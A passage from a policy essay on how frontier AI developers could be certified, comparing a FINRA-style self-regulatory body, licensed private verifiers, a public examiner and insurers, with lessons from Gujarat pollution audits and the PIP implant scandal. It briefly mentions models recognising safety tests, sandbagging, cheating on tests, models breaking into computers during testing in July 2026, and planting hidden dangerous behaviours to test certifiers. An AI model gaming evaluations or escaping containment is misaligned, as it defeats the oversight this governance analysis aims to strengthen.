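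None of these methods can show that a model has no harmful tendencies. A probe can detect only what somebody has trained it to detect, so it could miss a dangerous tendency that nobody has thought of. For now, interpretability gives a certifier better grounds for doubting a pass than for granting one. Brundage and colleagues likewise use a model's internals at AAL-2 to investigate sandbagging, and leave comprehensive interpretability work to AAL-3, which nobody can yet carry out.

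Li and colleagues want developers to report, with the results of each safety test, how easily models recognise the test. A standard could require this now, because their method only involves querying the model. If the certifier has access to the model's internals, the standard could also require the certifier to repeat the most important tests with steering and publish both sets of results.

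## Choosing who runs the scheme

Somebody has to write and update requirements like these, and somebody has to examine developers and punish those that fall short. There also has to be a way to replace whoever does this badly. American proposals give the work to an industry organisation under a government agency, to private verifiers that the government licenses and developers choose between, or to the government itself.

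| Task | Supervised SRO | Licensed verifiers | Public examiner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing rules | The industry body drafts them and an agency approves them | The government sets goals or minimum standards, and verifiers choose how to check them | The government, after consulting industry |
| Examining | The SRO's staff | A verifier the developer chooses | Government staff, perhaps with private help later |
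| Punishing | The SRO, with the agency able to act as well | The verifier can refuse a certificate; other penalties come from the government | The government |
| Replacing a body that fails | The agency overrules it, sanctions it or takes over its work | The government withdraws its licence and its clients go elsewhere | Congress changes the law or lets it expire |

### How FINRA and NERC work

The usual model for a supervised self-regulatory organization is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American brokerage firms under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, describes how it works. More than 3,000 firms belong to FINRA because they aren't allowed to trade securities otherwise, and their fees fund its budget of $1.3 billion, which is almost as large as the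 SEC's. FINRA writes rules on matters such as customer protection and record-keeping, then checks whether firms follow them. It can fine a firm, suspend it or ban it permanently. The firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court.

A minor change to FINRA's rules takes effect on publication, and the SEC has 60 days to reverse it. A major change first needs public comment and the SEC's approval, which often takes a few months. The faster process would suit the technical schedules of an AI standard, such as the rules for scoring a model that cheats on a test.

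FINRA's board has a public majority. According to FINRA's *Election Notice* (2026), the board has 22 to 25 members. One is the chief executive, ten come from the industry and the rest represent the public.

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) does a similar job for the power grid. Its standards were voluntary until a blackout in August 2003 cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Congress provided for mandatory standards in the Energy Policy Act of 2005, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) chose NERC to write and enforce them. FERC can approve a standard or send it back. It can also order NERC to propose one on a particular subject, but it cannot penalise an inadequate response, according to *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026). The SEC has more power over FINRA, because it can add to, delete from or cancel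 an SRO's rules.

### Why the government has to approve the rules

The US Constitution gives Congress the power to make law. Courts have let Congress pass some of that power to government agencies, but they are much less willing to let private bodies use it, especially against their own competitors. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let a majority of coal producers and miners set hours and wages for the rest.

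Under the private nondelegation doctrine, an SRO's rules can't take effect as law until a government body approves them. Thomas says some courts also seem to require that body to have the power to edit the rules. In 2022 a federal appeals court ruled against the SRO that Congress created for horse racing because the Federal Trade Commission could reject its rules but not rewrite them. Within weeks, Congress gave the Commission the power to rewrite them.

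An AI law modelled on NERC might therefore face a challenge that one modelled on FINRA would not. Under the doctrine, a court might also object if only the SRO could punish its members.

A scheme based purely on contract avoids this problem because its members agree to the rules and the state does not impose them. But a developer could refuse to join, and rivals who agree among themselves to delay products may break antitrust law. Supporters of a self-regulatory organization (SRO) want a statute mainly to solve these two problems.

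### The proposals for an AI SRO

Thomas argues that competition stops developers from being as careful as they would like. If a company takes longer to test a model, it releases the model later and may lose customers and investors. He cites Anthropic, which gave up a safety guarantee for new models and said that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". If every frontier developer had to join one body and follow its rules, none would lose business to a less careful rival by following them. The body could also use the developers' expertise and pay its staff market salaries.

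Thomas proposed an AI version of FINRA in April 2026, and Google published its own version in June. On 14 July Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called for an industry-funded standards body under federal supervision. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* outlines Google's plan. Developers would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Submission would be voluntary at first and later required to release a model in the United States.

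Three days after Hassabis's essay, Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator that would vet models with industry input (carried in Claims Journal as *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the plan, which would have the new body report to the SEC. Thomas doubts that the SEC is a good choice, since it knows how to oversee self-regulatory organizations but lacks the technical expertise and security clearances to evaluate models for cyber or biological threats. He would build the supervisor from part of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body.

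In Thomas's design, the supervisor could ask the SRO for a rule on a stated subject by a deadline, and write the rule itself if the response was inadequate. FERC has the first of these powers and the SEC has the second. The SRO's technical staff would draft rules and design tests, and a separate enforcement staff would examine developers throughout a model's life. A model would have to pass safety evaluations before deployment, even if only the developer's own staff would use it. The SRO would impose lighter penalties, such as extra tests, and leave long suspensions and large fines mostly to the supervisor.

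### Industry capture and the board

One objection is that the developers would control the body meant to regulate them, and FINRA's history gives this some support. In the early 1990s, its predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), owned the Nasdaq stock market and regulated its dealers. Those dealers avoided quoting prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices wide. In 1996 the SEC found that NASD had failed to oversee the market properly and that dealers had too much influence over its regulatory work. The SEC ordered 14 reforms, including more independent representation in NASD's governance.

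Thomas proposes giving independent governors a majority on the AI board, by two or three seats. Member companies would elect the industry governors, because a company with its own seat could push for rules that hurt its rivals. In April he had wanted a seat for every company. An independent governor would need the support of most industry governors and most independent ones, and the supervisor could veto the choice.

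A majority of two or three seats is narrow. On a board of five industry governors and seven independents, the industry side could win a vote by persuading only two independents. The Council on Foreign Relations calls one form of this risk "composition drift", in which conflicts of interest among the public members gradually shift the board's priorities. Thomas's rule for appointments would also let the industry governors block any independent candidate they expected to be strict. If they blocked enough candidates, the independents could lose their majority as seats went unfilled, so the statute would need to keep departing governors in office until someone replaced them.

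In November 2026 FINRA asked the SEC to let it replace its public-majority board with a smaller one on which industry governors would outnumber public ones by one or two, according to Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026). FINRA argues that the old conflict ended when NASD sold Nasdaq in 2006, and that its professional staff, independent hearings and SEC oversight would still protect the public. It may be right about finance, but the request shows that an SRO can seek looser safeguards long after the scandal that led to them, so an AI statute should itself fix the board's composition.

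Thomas also expects rivalry to limit capture, because each developer finds different rules expensive and so some company will always gain from seeing a given rule enforced. That seems plausible when one company is breaking a rule that the others follow. Rivalry helps much less when a rule is too lenient on everyone, because all developers benefit from a generous risk limit.

In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, former Treasury official Graham Steele (2026) accepts that self-regulatory organisations (SROs) can play a narrow role in governing AI but argues that they cannot replace public oversight. American financial supervision fits his argument. FINRA, an SRO, supervises brokers, but public examiners from the Federal Reserve supervise the largest banks, whose failure could bring down others. Bank supervision is probably the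 closer precedent for a technology that might cause a catastrophe.

Thomas could reply that his SRO would not replace public oversight, since an agency would approve its rules and could punish its members directly. How far that answers Steele depends on how actively the agency supervises. The SEC had powers over NASD throughout the years when dealers avoided odd-eighth quotes, but two economists were the first to draw attention to the pattern, in 1994.

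A supervisor can also take work away from an SRO. In November 2026 the SEC proposed taking direct control of the Consolidated Audit Trail, a database of trading records that FINRA and the stock exchanges run together. National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in* reports that the SEC concluded that sharing control among 29 SROs made the system hard to administer. The SEC can plan to take over partly because a working database already exists and a contractor can run it. Replacing a frontier AI SRO would be harder if most of the people who understood its tests worked there or at the developers.

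### Licensed verifiers in competition

The case for several private verifiers rests on how little anyone knows about overseeing AI. A single SRO or government agency has to choose one approach, and if it chooses badly, every developer follows bad rules. Competing verifiers can try different methods, and the government can revoke one verifier's licence while the others keep working.

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose "regulatory markets", in which the government sets the outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators to achieve them. Each AI company must buy the services of one of these regulators, which compete to find the cheapest and most effective way to achieve those outcomes.

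Dean Ball, a policy researcher, proposes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that the government authorise several private bodies to certify that developers meet a heightened standard of care. Certification would protect a developer from lawsuits over harm caused by customers who misuse its models. If a criminal used a certified developer's model to commit fraud, for instance, the victim could sue the criminal but generally not the developer. Joining would be voluntary, so the new system would have to be more attractive to developers than existing law. A private body could also help developers share safety research, which antitrust law makes risky for them to do directly.

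The liability shield motivates developers only as far as they fear being sued. Thomas points out that developers will tend to discount the cost of a catastrophe because the damages would exceed what they could pay. The shield would therefore give them little reason to guard against the worst harms. Because it concerns misuse by customers, it probably would not have applied to the July 2026 break-ins, when the models were being tested and no customer was involved.

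California considered a similar bargain in SB 813. When Thomas wrote in April 2026, the bill would have let licensed verifiers give liability benefits to the companies they verified. The act that passed in September gives developers much less protection.

### The race to lenient verifiers

If developers choose their verifiers, a verifier can win business by being easy to satisfy. Hadfield and Clark propose that the government judge verifiers by results and revoke the licences of those that perform badly. That could work for common harms, such as billing errors, which would soon show up in the figures.

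Judging verifiers by outcomes works badly for catastrophes because they are rare. Suppose the clients of a strict verifier have a 1% chance of a serious incident each year, and those of a lenient one have a 5% chance. After five years, the strict verifier has a 95% chance of a clean record and the lenient one has a 77% chance. The government would usually see two clean records and have no reason to prefer either verifier. To tell them apart sooner, it would have to test the models itself. Thomas similarly argues that checking whether verifiers deliver the required outcomes would force the government to duplicate their work.

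Another answer is to punish a verifier's clients together. In the private governance model, as Thomas describes it, a safety lapse by one client can cause the government to decertify the verifier, and every client then loses its liability shield. Developers should therefore want a strict verifier, so that they don't lose their protection because of a careless client.

This works poorly when there are few developers. Suppose five developers each have a 2% chance a year of a lapse serious enough to end their body's certification. If they all join one body, each has almost a 10% chance of losing its shield that year. A developer that could form a body alone would have only a 2% chance, and no other member would demand that the body be strict. Thomas suggests requiring a minimum number of members. But if the minimum were four and there were only seven developers, there could be only one body,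 which would be much like an SRO.

Decertification would also be hard to use. The government would have to remove protection from several of the country's leading AI companies because of one company's mistake, and the companies could reasonably call that unfair. They would know that the government might hesitate, which would weaken the threat.

Comparing verifiers directly is a better check on leniency. If two verifiers assess the same developer separately and one keeps finding fewer problems, the government can investigate without waiting for an accident.

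### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act is the main federal bill that would use licensed verifiers, but they would judge only whether very large developers' safety frameworks are adequate. The Secretary of Commerce would keep the power to stop a model. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the Secretary would first have to find that the developer's activity "presents an imminent catastrophic risk".

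A verifier's conclusion that a developer's safeguards are too weak would not by itself show that disaster is imminent. A scheme therefore needs a response less drastic than an emergency measure, such as delaying the next release until the verifier is satisfied.

The bill, as Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it in July, would have barred states from placing new obligations on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised version that would preserve more protective state laws, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a Politico report that she might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Her version would also require audits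 and disclosures when AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement.

If state laws survive, they could provide a check on lenient federal verifiers. The original bill would have stopped states from adding stricter audits. Trahan's version would let Illinois or California add them, and their auditors' findings would show whether the federal verifiers were missing things. The drawback is that developers might have to satisfy several sets of examiners. At a panel on 1 December, Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, argued for a harmonised national approach. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, objected to a provision blocking state laws for three years, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

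Connecticut has also passed legislation, which Tam describes in *United States*, a survey of the new rules, as narrower than that of California, New York and Illinois. It focuses on internal channels for reporting risks and on protecting whistleblowers. Examiners could use reports made through these channels to decide what to investigate at a developer.

### A public examiner

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), starts from the view that how much risk is acceptable is a public decision. On that view, developers and private examiners can supply evidence, but only the government should judge whether a safety framework is adequate. The FRONTIER Act would give that judgement to a private verifier.

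Under ARI's plan, the government would set minimum standards and revise them on a fixed cycle. A revision could change the technical requirements but could not reduce the public's margin of safety. One government team would test models, and another would examine each developer's practices, modelled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks. ARI wants both because tests can show that a model crossed a threshold and the developer did not respond, while inspections can show that the developer never ran a required test.

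Private verifiers would join only when the government certified that enough capable ones existed, and only to check whether developers follow their frameworks. ARI sets out three phases:

1. The government does all the examinations.
2. In each area of risk, the developer also chooses an accredited verifier, so two examiners look at the same thing.
3. Two verifiers examine each area, one chosen by the developer and one by the government. The government still does a share of the examinations itself.

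Phase two provides a comparison between two examiners' findings, which a market of verifiers lacks. Any marked difference would prompt a review, and a verifier that had acted in bad faith could lose its accreditation. Keeping some government examinations in phase three would let officials continue checking verifiers' work.

A public examiner also has an advantage in protecting secrets. The Council on Foreign Relations points out that tests of frontier models will produce findings that are national security assets, and that a body with early access to every developer's models would be a leading target for spies. A government examiner would at least have staff with clearances and established procedures for classified findings. Several competing verifiers would give spies several targets, probably with uneven defences.

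Many of the congressional proposals that Crowell & Moring describe would give the government a larger role, but few would create a full examiner. Josh Gottheimer's Stop Rogue AI Act would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal standards agency, write rules only for organisations' secure use of AI agents. Senator Mark Warner's framework comes closer to a full examiner, because NIST would lead a process for testing and verifying models. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would pause advanced AI development until a federal agency existed to protect the public from its risks.

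### Staff and political control

Thomas doubts that a public examiner could hire the people it needed. He puts the pay of a good AI engineer at roughly $1 million a year, and Congress does not let civil servants earn that much. He concedes that Congress could in theory give an ordinary agency industry funding, freedom over pay and faster procedures, but argues that in practice it gives these advantages to SROs.

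ARI proposes to recruit experts using the special hiring and pay powers of a national laboratory. It admits that the government probably could not keep up with continuous examination as developers and models multiplied, so ARI would eventually bring in private verifiers. This seems reasonable for the present handful of companies. But the plan cannot begin unless the government can recruit the first few dozen experts, because phase one depends entirely on them.

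Political control is a harder problem. According to Thomas, the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* lets the president fire the heads of independent agencies at will. A president could therefore press a public examiner to approve a political ally's model or hold back a critic's. ARI itself says the Trump administration has been regularly blocking model releases based on unspecified criteria.

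ARI would limit such orders by law. An emergency order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. These limits protect developers from government overreach but do little if the government fails to act. A president who opposed regulation could leave examiners' posts empty or appoint someone who found every framework adequate, and no developer would challenge this in court. ARI's rule against lowering safety margins would help if someone enforced it.

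Thomas argues that an SRO would recover some independence, because the president could not remove its board. But under the private nondelegation doctrine, the board's rules would still need approval from an agency whose head the president could dismiss. Under a hostile president, the board could keep existing rules in force and continue examining developers, but it could not make new rules without the agency's approval. Licensed verifiers would face a similar problem, since a president could influence who received or lost a licence.

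No American arrangement with the force of law can therefore be fully independent of the president. A scheme can spread the risk by giving more than one institution the power to inspect and report. An SRO board, a state government and a court are each harder for a president to control than a single agency.

### How to divide the work

The three options can be combined, because different bodies can do different tasks. Industry engineers are well placed to draft test procedures, and an SRO's fast track would let them revise those procedures as models change. Developers have a much weaker claim to decide how much risk the public should bear. For example, METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon has a wide confidence interval. A technical committee could decide how to calculate that interval, but the government should decide whether to apply safeguards when only the upper end crosses a threshold,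 because that is a decision about acceptable risk.

Private verifiers could check whether developers follow their frameworks, as long as a second examiner repeated some of the work. A public body should judge whether the frameworks are adequate, as ARI proposes, and it would also need the power to stop a release. If that body fails, a licence can't simply pass to somebody else. ARI's plan would end after nine years unless Congress renewed it. This would force a review, but if Congress was deadlocked, it could also leave no federal rules. A safer version would keep the existing standards in force until Congress replaced them.

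None of the federal proposals had become law by early December 2026. The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but Donald Trump remained president, and any bill not passed before the new Congress met in January would have to be reintroduced. Tam describes the administration as mostly favouring voluntary, industry-led safeguards. No statute authorised its plan for a FINRA-style regulator, although Hassabis had wanted such a body working before the end of the year.

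Thomas suggests starting without Congress. The president could use the Defense Production Act, a law for mobilising industry, to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers that would be exempt from antitrust liability. The resulting body would write testing guidelines for CAISI to approve, and federal agencies would buy only from developers that complied. A developer that valued its freedom more than its government sales could still leave, unless it had signed a contract that made leaving expensive.

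## Selecting, paying and accrediting the certifier

In most kinds of certification, the company being examined chooses the certifier and pays its bill. A certifier that reports a serious fault may therefore lose the client, and a reputation for leniency may attract others. It is hard to measure how much this distorts findings, because outsiders rarely know what an honest examiner would have reported, but an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat did so.

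### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 Gujarat has required factories with a high potential to pollute to submit a yearly audit of their emissions. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year. The safeguards looked strict on paper: audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the state regulator could strike off an auditor for inaccurate reports.

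Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement at 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. For two years, 233 plants chosen at random followed new rules and 240 followed the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
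- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, about $900. Plants under the old rules reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, which was less than the required measurements would have cost at most of them.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeats. It ranged from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

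Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also repeated readings at plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors. For dust and soot from boilers, auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the legal limit, but the repeat readings showed that 59% exceeded it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' figures fell just below the limit, compared with 19% of the repeat readings. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

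The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported higher pollution at the plants where the new rules applied. The improvement therefore came from the rules and not from better auditors signing up.

The plants also polluted less, with average emissions 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new rules about six months after the last audits. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from J-PAL, the research network to which the four researchers belong, gives this as a 28% cut. The 0.21 estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules, and it falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap the most extreme readings. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues connect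 this to the fact that the regulator saved its harshest penalties for plants far over the limit. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or power to about a tenth of the plants. Honest audits would probably have achieved much less if the regulator had not acted on them.

The experiment cannot show which of the four parts mattered most, because every plant under the new rules got all of them. There is some evidence that the accuracy bonus mattered, since reported pollution jumped under the new rules just as the bonus began, but not elsewhere. The old rules already included rotation and the threat of striking off, so those two safeguards were not enough by themselves.

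Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors across the state in 2015. Software now assigns them, so neither auditors nor officials have any say in who audits a particular firm, according to J-PAL. India's national environment audit rules of August 2025 also require random assignment, as an extract published by TaxTMI shows. However, Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* argues that gaps in authority and transparency could undermine the auditors' credibility.

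### A certifier with five clients

A Gujarat auditor that lost one factory could look for another among hundreds, but a certifier of frontier developers might have only five clients. If they all pay the same fee, losing one cuts its revenue by 20%. Suppose the certifier takes in $10 million a year and spends $9 million, mostly on salaries. Losing one client would turn its $1 million profit into a $1 million loss, at least until it dismissed some staff. A certifier with the same revenue and costs but 100 equal clients would still make a $900,000 profit after losing one.

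Having few clients also weakens the threat of losing a licence. Let *v* be what one client is worth to the certifier over the years it is likely to stay, and suppose that a strict finding makes the client 25 percentage points more likely to leave. Leniency then saves the certifier 0.25*v* on average. If somebody exposes the leniency and the certifier loses its licence, it loses all *n* clients, worth *nv*. Leniency is therefore financially worthwhile whenever the chance of exposure is below 0.25/*n*. That threshold is 5% for a certifier with five clients and 0.25% for one with 100. If only a rare accident would expose a lenient certifier, the chance could easily be below 5%.

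Credit ratings provide some evidence that this matters in practice. Strobl and Xia, cited by Duflo and colleagues, compared two agencies that rated the same companies. The companies paid one agency, and investors paid the other. Their ratings differed more where the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

The international ethics code for accountants addresses this problem by requiring extra safeguards when one listed company provides more than 15% of an audit firm's fees for two years running. A firm that certified only frontier AI developers would need at least seven clients to keep each under 15%, and there may not be seven such developers. A large accounting firm would easily stay under the limit because of its other clients, but it might also hope to sell the developer tax advice or consulting, which would give it another reason to keep the developer happy.

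### The PIP breast implants

Many of Gujarat's auditors probably reported figures they had not measured. A certifier can also complete every required step and still miss a fraud if the client decides what the certifier sees.

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants that went to hundreds of thousands of women. It filled many of the implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel in its approved design. As the notified body, the German certifier TÜV Rheinland assessed PIP's quality system and visited the company eight times between 1998 and 2008, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017). TÜV Rheinland announced every visit in advance, and it never examined PIP's business records or had the implants inspected. PIP's staff hid the industrial silicone before the inspectors came. French officials discovered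 the silicone in 2010 and took the implants off the market.

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, argued that PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have revealed the wrong silicone. The Court of Justice held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or read business records, but had to take all necessary steps once it had evidence that a device might not comply. The court left damages to national law, and Germany's highest civil court dismissed Schmitt's claim later that year. French courts contradicted one another. A court in Toulon found against TÜV Rheinland in 2013, an appeal court reversed that in 2015, and in 2021 an appeal court in Paris held that the certifier had been negligent. A certifier deciding how thoroughly to inspect would probably not worry much about a judgment that might come eleven years later, and only in some countries.

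The EU's Medical Devices Regulation of 2017 closed several of these gaps. Notified bodies must now visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years and test samples. For the riskiest devices, they must, where appropriate, check that the quantity of material a manufacturer bought matches the number of devices it made. They must carry liability insurance. A lead auditor should normally spend no more than three consecutive years on one manufacturer. Manufacturers still choose and pay the notified body, but they must disclose earlier applications to other bodies, which makes it harder to seek certification elsewhere after a refusal.

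The check on quantities would work well for frontier AI. An examiner could compare the computing power a developer bought or rented with the amount its declared training runs used. A large difference might have an innocent explanation, such as a surge in customers, but it could also be due to an undisclosed model.

### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it does | Main weakness with few developers |
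|---|---|---|
| Assignment by a public body | Stops the developer from picking a lenient certifier | Conflicts of interest may leave only one eligible certifier |
| Pooled fees | Separates the certifier's pay from the developer's goodwill | A few large payers can press together for a smaller pool |
| Rotation | Gives the certifier less to gain from pleasing a client | A newcomer must learn very complex systems, and there are few certifiers to rotate |
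| Back-checks | Expose false reports | There are only a few reports to sample |
| Certifier liability | Makes a careless certifier pay damages | Damages may far exceed what the certifier owns |
| Mandatory insurance | Makes the firm that assesses the risk pay for harm | Few premiums have to cover a possibly enormous loss |

Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of their package depend on one another. If fees rose without back-checks, plants could still bribe their auditors. With back-checks but no random assignment, auditors hoping for repeat business would still benefit from a reputation for leniency. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee did not cover the cost of the work. An AI scheme that adopted only the cheapest of these measures might therefore gain very little.

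Pooling fees should be relatively easy. Brundage and colleagues put the cost of a moderately deep audit at $1 million or more. Auditing five developers and repeating a fifth of the work would cost about $6 million a year, which is very little for companies that spend billions on development. A statute or the scheme's rulebook should set the levy, because developers that negotiated it each year could punish a strict certifier by cutting its budget.

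Assigning a certifier is harder because there may be few to choose from. If only three are competent to examine a frontier developer, and two of them have advised it or employ its former staff, only one is left. Where several are eligible, a lottery seems better than an official's decision, because an official under political pressure could send a lenient certifier to a friendly company or a hostile one to a critic.

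When Congress reformed company auditing in 2002, three former chairmen of the SEC testified in favour of requiring companies to change auditors periodically, but Congress did not adopt the idea. Frequent changes would be wasteful for frontier AI, because a certifier might need a year to understand one company's systems. A fixed term of perhaps four years, which the developer could not shorten or renew, would give the certifier time to learn the systems and remove much of its incentive to please the developer.

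Back-checks have to work differently when there are few audits. If the checker repeats one audit in five, a certifier that falsified one report has an 80% chance of escaping the check. It would be better to repeat a random fifth of the tests within every audit. A certifier that misreported ten tests would then have about an 11% chance (0.8^10) that the checker repeated none of them. This suits tests and records, which can be compared directly. Two honest examiners may disagree about whether a safety framework is adequate, so that kind of disagreement should lead to an explanation rather than a penalty.

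Liability deters a certifier only up to the amount it can pay. PIP's victims did not reach that limit with TÜV Rheinland because it was so big, but a specialist AI certifier that earns $1 million from an audit could not pay billions in damages. Once a judgment is large enough to bankrupt the certifier, a larger one would not make it any more careful. If the law held certifiers responsible for every disaster, small ones would probably leave the market. It seems more sensible to make certifiers liable for false statements and for ignoring evidence of a fault, and to require them to carry a minimum amount of insurance.

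### Insurers as verifiers

In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, law professor Gabriel Weil (2026) argues that these repairs leave the incentives too weak, and that the law should require frontier developers to carry liability insurance and let the insurer do the verifying. Insurers would have reason to judge the risk accurately, because they pay the claims if they underestimate it and lose the client to a competitor if they overestimate it. An insurer could hire the same specialists as a certifier, monitor the developer throughout the policy, and refuse to continue cover until the developer fixes a fault. The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers were solvent, neither of which requires it to understand AI.

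Weil bases part of the case on Underwriters Laboratories (UL), whose safety mark appears on billions of products. UL began in 1894 as the Underwriters' Electrical Bureau, backed by fire insurers who needed honest assessments of electrical equipment because they paid when buildings burned. On this account, UL earned its reputation while it answered to the insurers. Manufacturers now pay for its tests, and supporters of private certification often cite UL because people trust it anyway. This arrangement works because the people who buy a toaster are usually the ones it might hurt, so manufacturers need a mark that buyers trust. A frontier developer's customers have less reason to demand rigorous tests, since a model may break into the computers of a company that never used it.

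Insurers were probably not the only reason for UL's success, since electrical codes that call for listed equipment also gave manufacturers a reason to seek its mark. Still, the comparison shows a real difference between plugs and frontier AI. American car insurers provide a more recent example by funding the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which rates cars partly on how well they avoid hitting pedestrians, who have no say in which car a driver buys.

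### Pricing a catastrophe without loss data

Insurers have no record of AI catastrophes comparable to the millions of accidents they use to price car insurance. Weil argues that they need only a price at which they are willing to provide cover, set higher where the evidence is thin. By his account, they insured satellite launches before they had a history of satellite losses, and in 1957 they formed pools to cover nuclear reactors that had never melted down. For AI, they could consider a model's training compute, its safety evaluations and how widely the developer deploys it. Developers whose systems were hard to assess would pay more, which would give them a reason to be open.

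As a rough calculation, suppose a catastrophe would do $100 billion of damage and a policy pays at most $5 billion. Five developers have each operated for four years without a catastrophe, which makes 20 developer-years. By the arithmetic used earlier for clean test results, this record is compatible with a yearly chance of a catastrophe of up to about 14% per developer. The insurer should expect to pay out $700 million a year on each policy if the chance is 14%, but only $500,000 if it is 1 in 10,000. The loss record cannot narrow that range, so the insurer has to rely on experts' judgement of the same evaluations that a certifier would use.

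The insurer would at least lose money if it judged badly, but only up to the policy limit. In this example it bears a twentieth of the damage, so its premium would reflect a twentieth of the expected harm. It might also go years before losing any money. If the true chance of a claim is 2% a year, an insurer that charges as if it were 0.5% has a 90% chance of five years without a claim. During those years it would win customers from more careful rivals.

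The nuclear example supports a modest version of the argument. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, private insurers covered about $60 million per reactor. The federal government promised up to $500 million more, and the law capped the operator's liability at the sum of the two. The insurers priced only the first and smallest part of the possible loss.

Weil accepts much of this and limits the proposal to harms that private capital can pay for. For larger harms, he suggests making every frontier developer pay a share of the cost of any catastrophe one of them causes, with a public backstop above that. Courts could also award punitive damages after near misses. Insurers would have to disclose their risk assessments and be liable for false ones, and the government would monitor the risks that premiums don't reflect.

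He also argues that precautions that reduce ordinary claims, such as stronger containment and closer monitoring, also reduce the chance of catastrophe. This is convincing for break-ins like those of July 2026, which an insurer could price and might have to pay for, but less so for a model that can help somebody make a pathogen, because it might not cause any small losses before it caused a huge one. Mandatory insurance therefore looks like a good way to deal with common harms and put another well-informed examiner inside the company, but someone who does not depend on the premium would still have to judge the catastrophic risks.

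### What ISO/IEC 42006 requires of certifiers

Accreditation covers a certifier's competence and internal rules, but the client usually still chooses and pays the certifier. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, applies to certifiers that audit companies against ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard for AI. It adds AI-specific requirements, such as what an audit team must know about the technology, to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers.

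The general standard allows clients to pay their certifiers, but recognises that this threatens impartiality. A certifier must analyse its sources of income and show that commercial pressure does not compromise its decisions. It must also have insurance or reserves to cover its liabilities. The person who decides on a certificate must not have taken part in the audit. A certifier that has advised a company on its management system must normally wait at least two years before certifying that system.

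A certifier with five clients would be just as dependent on them after documenting that dependence in detail. Accreditation to ISO/IEC 42006 shows that a certifier can audit a management system, but not that it can test whether a model can write malicious software. A frontier scheme would need to accredit testing skills separately.

An accreditation body could test a certifier by planting faults for it to find. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by the economist David Rahman, in which an inspector's employer secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. The accreditation body could give the certifier a model trained to have a hidden dangerous behaviour or, with a developer's consent, plant signs of a break-in among the developer's records. A certifier that missed most of the planted faults would not be competent, even if its paperwork was in order,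 but finding them all would show only that it could find the kinds of fault somebody had thought to plant.

Accreditation bodies charge certifiers fees, so they could face the same conflict of interest as the certifiers. Each EU country may have only one national accreditation body, and these bodies may not compete with one another, so a certifier has little opportunity to choose a lenient one.

### California's two laws

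California's governor signed AB 1405 and SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The signed SB 813 omits two protections against lawsuits that earlier versions would have given developers. Weil wrote in July that the bill would have shielded developers from lawsuits and that it had failed, which is right about the shield but not about the bill. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a page from a Californian news organisation, summarises the successive versions. In an early version, a developer sued for injury or property damage could defend itself by showing that a state-approved private body had certified its model. A later version weakened this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the victim could try to disprove.

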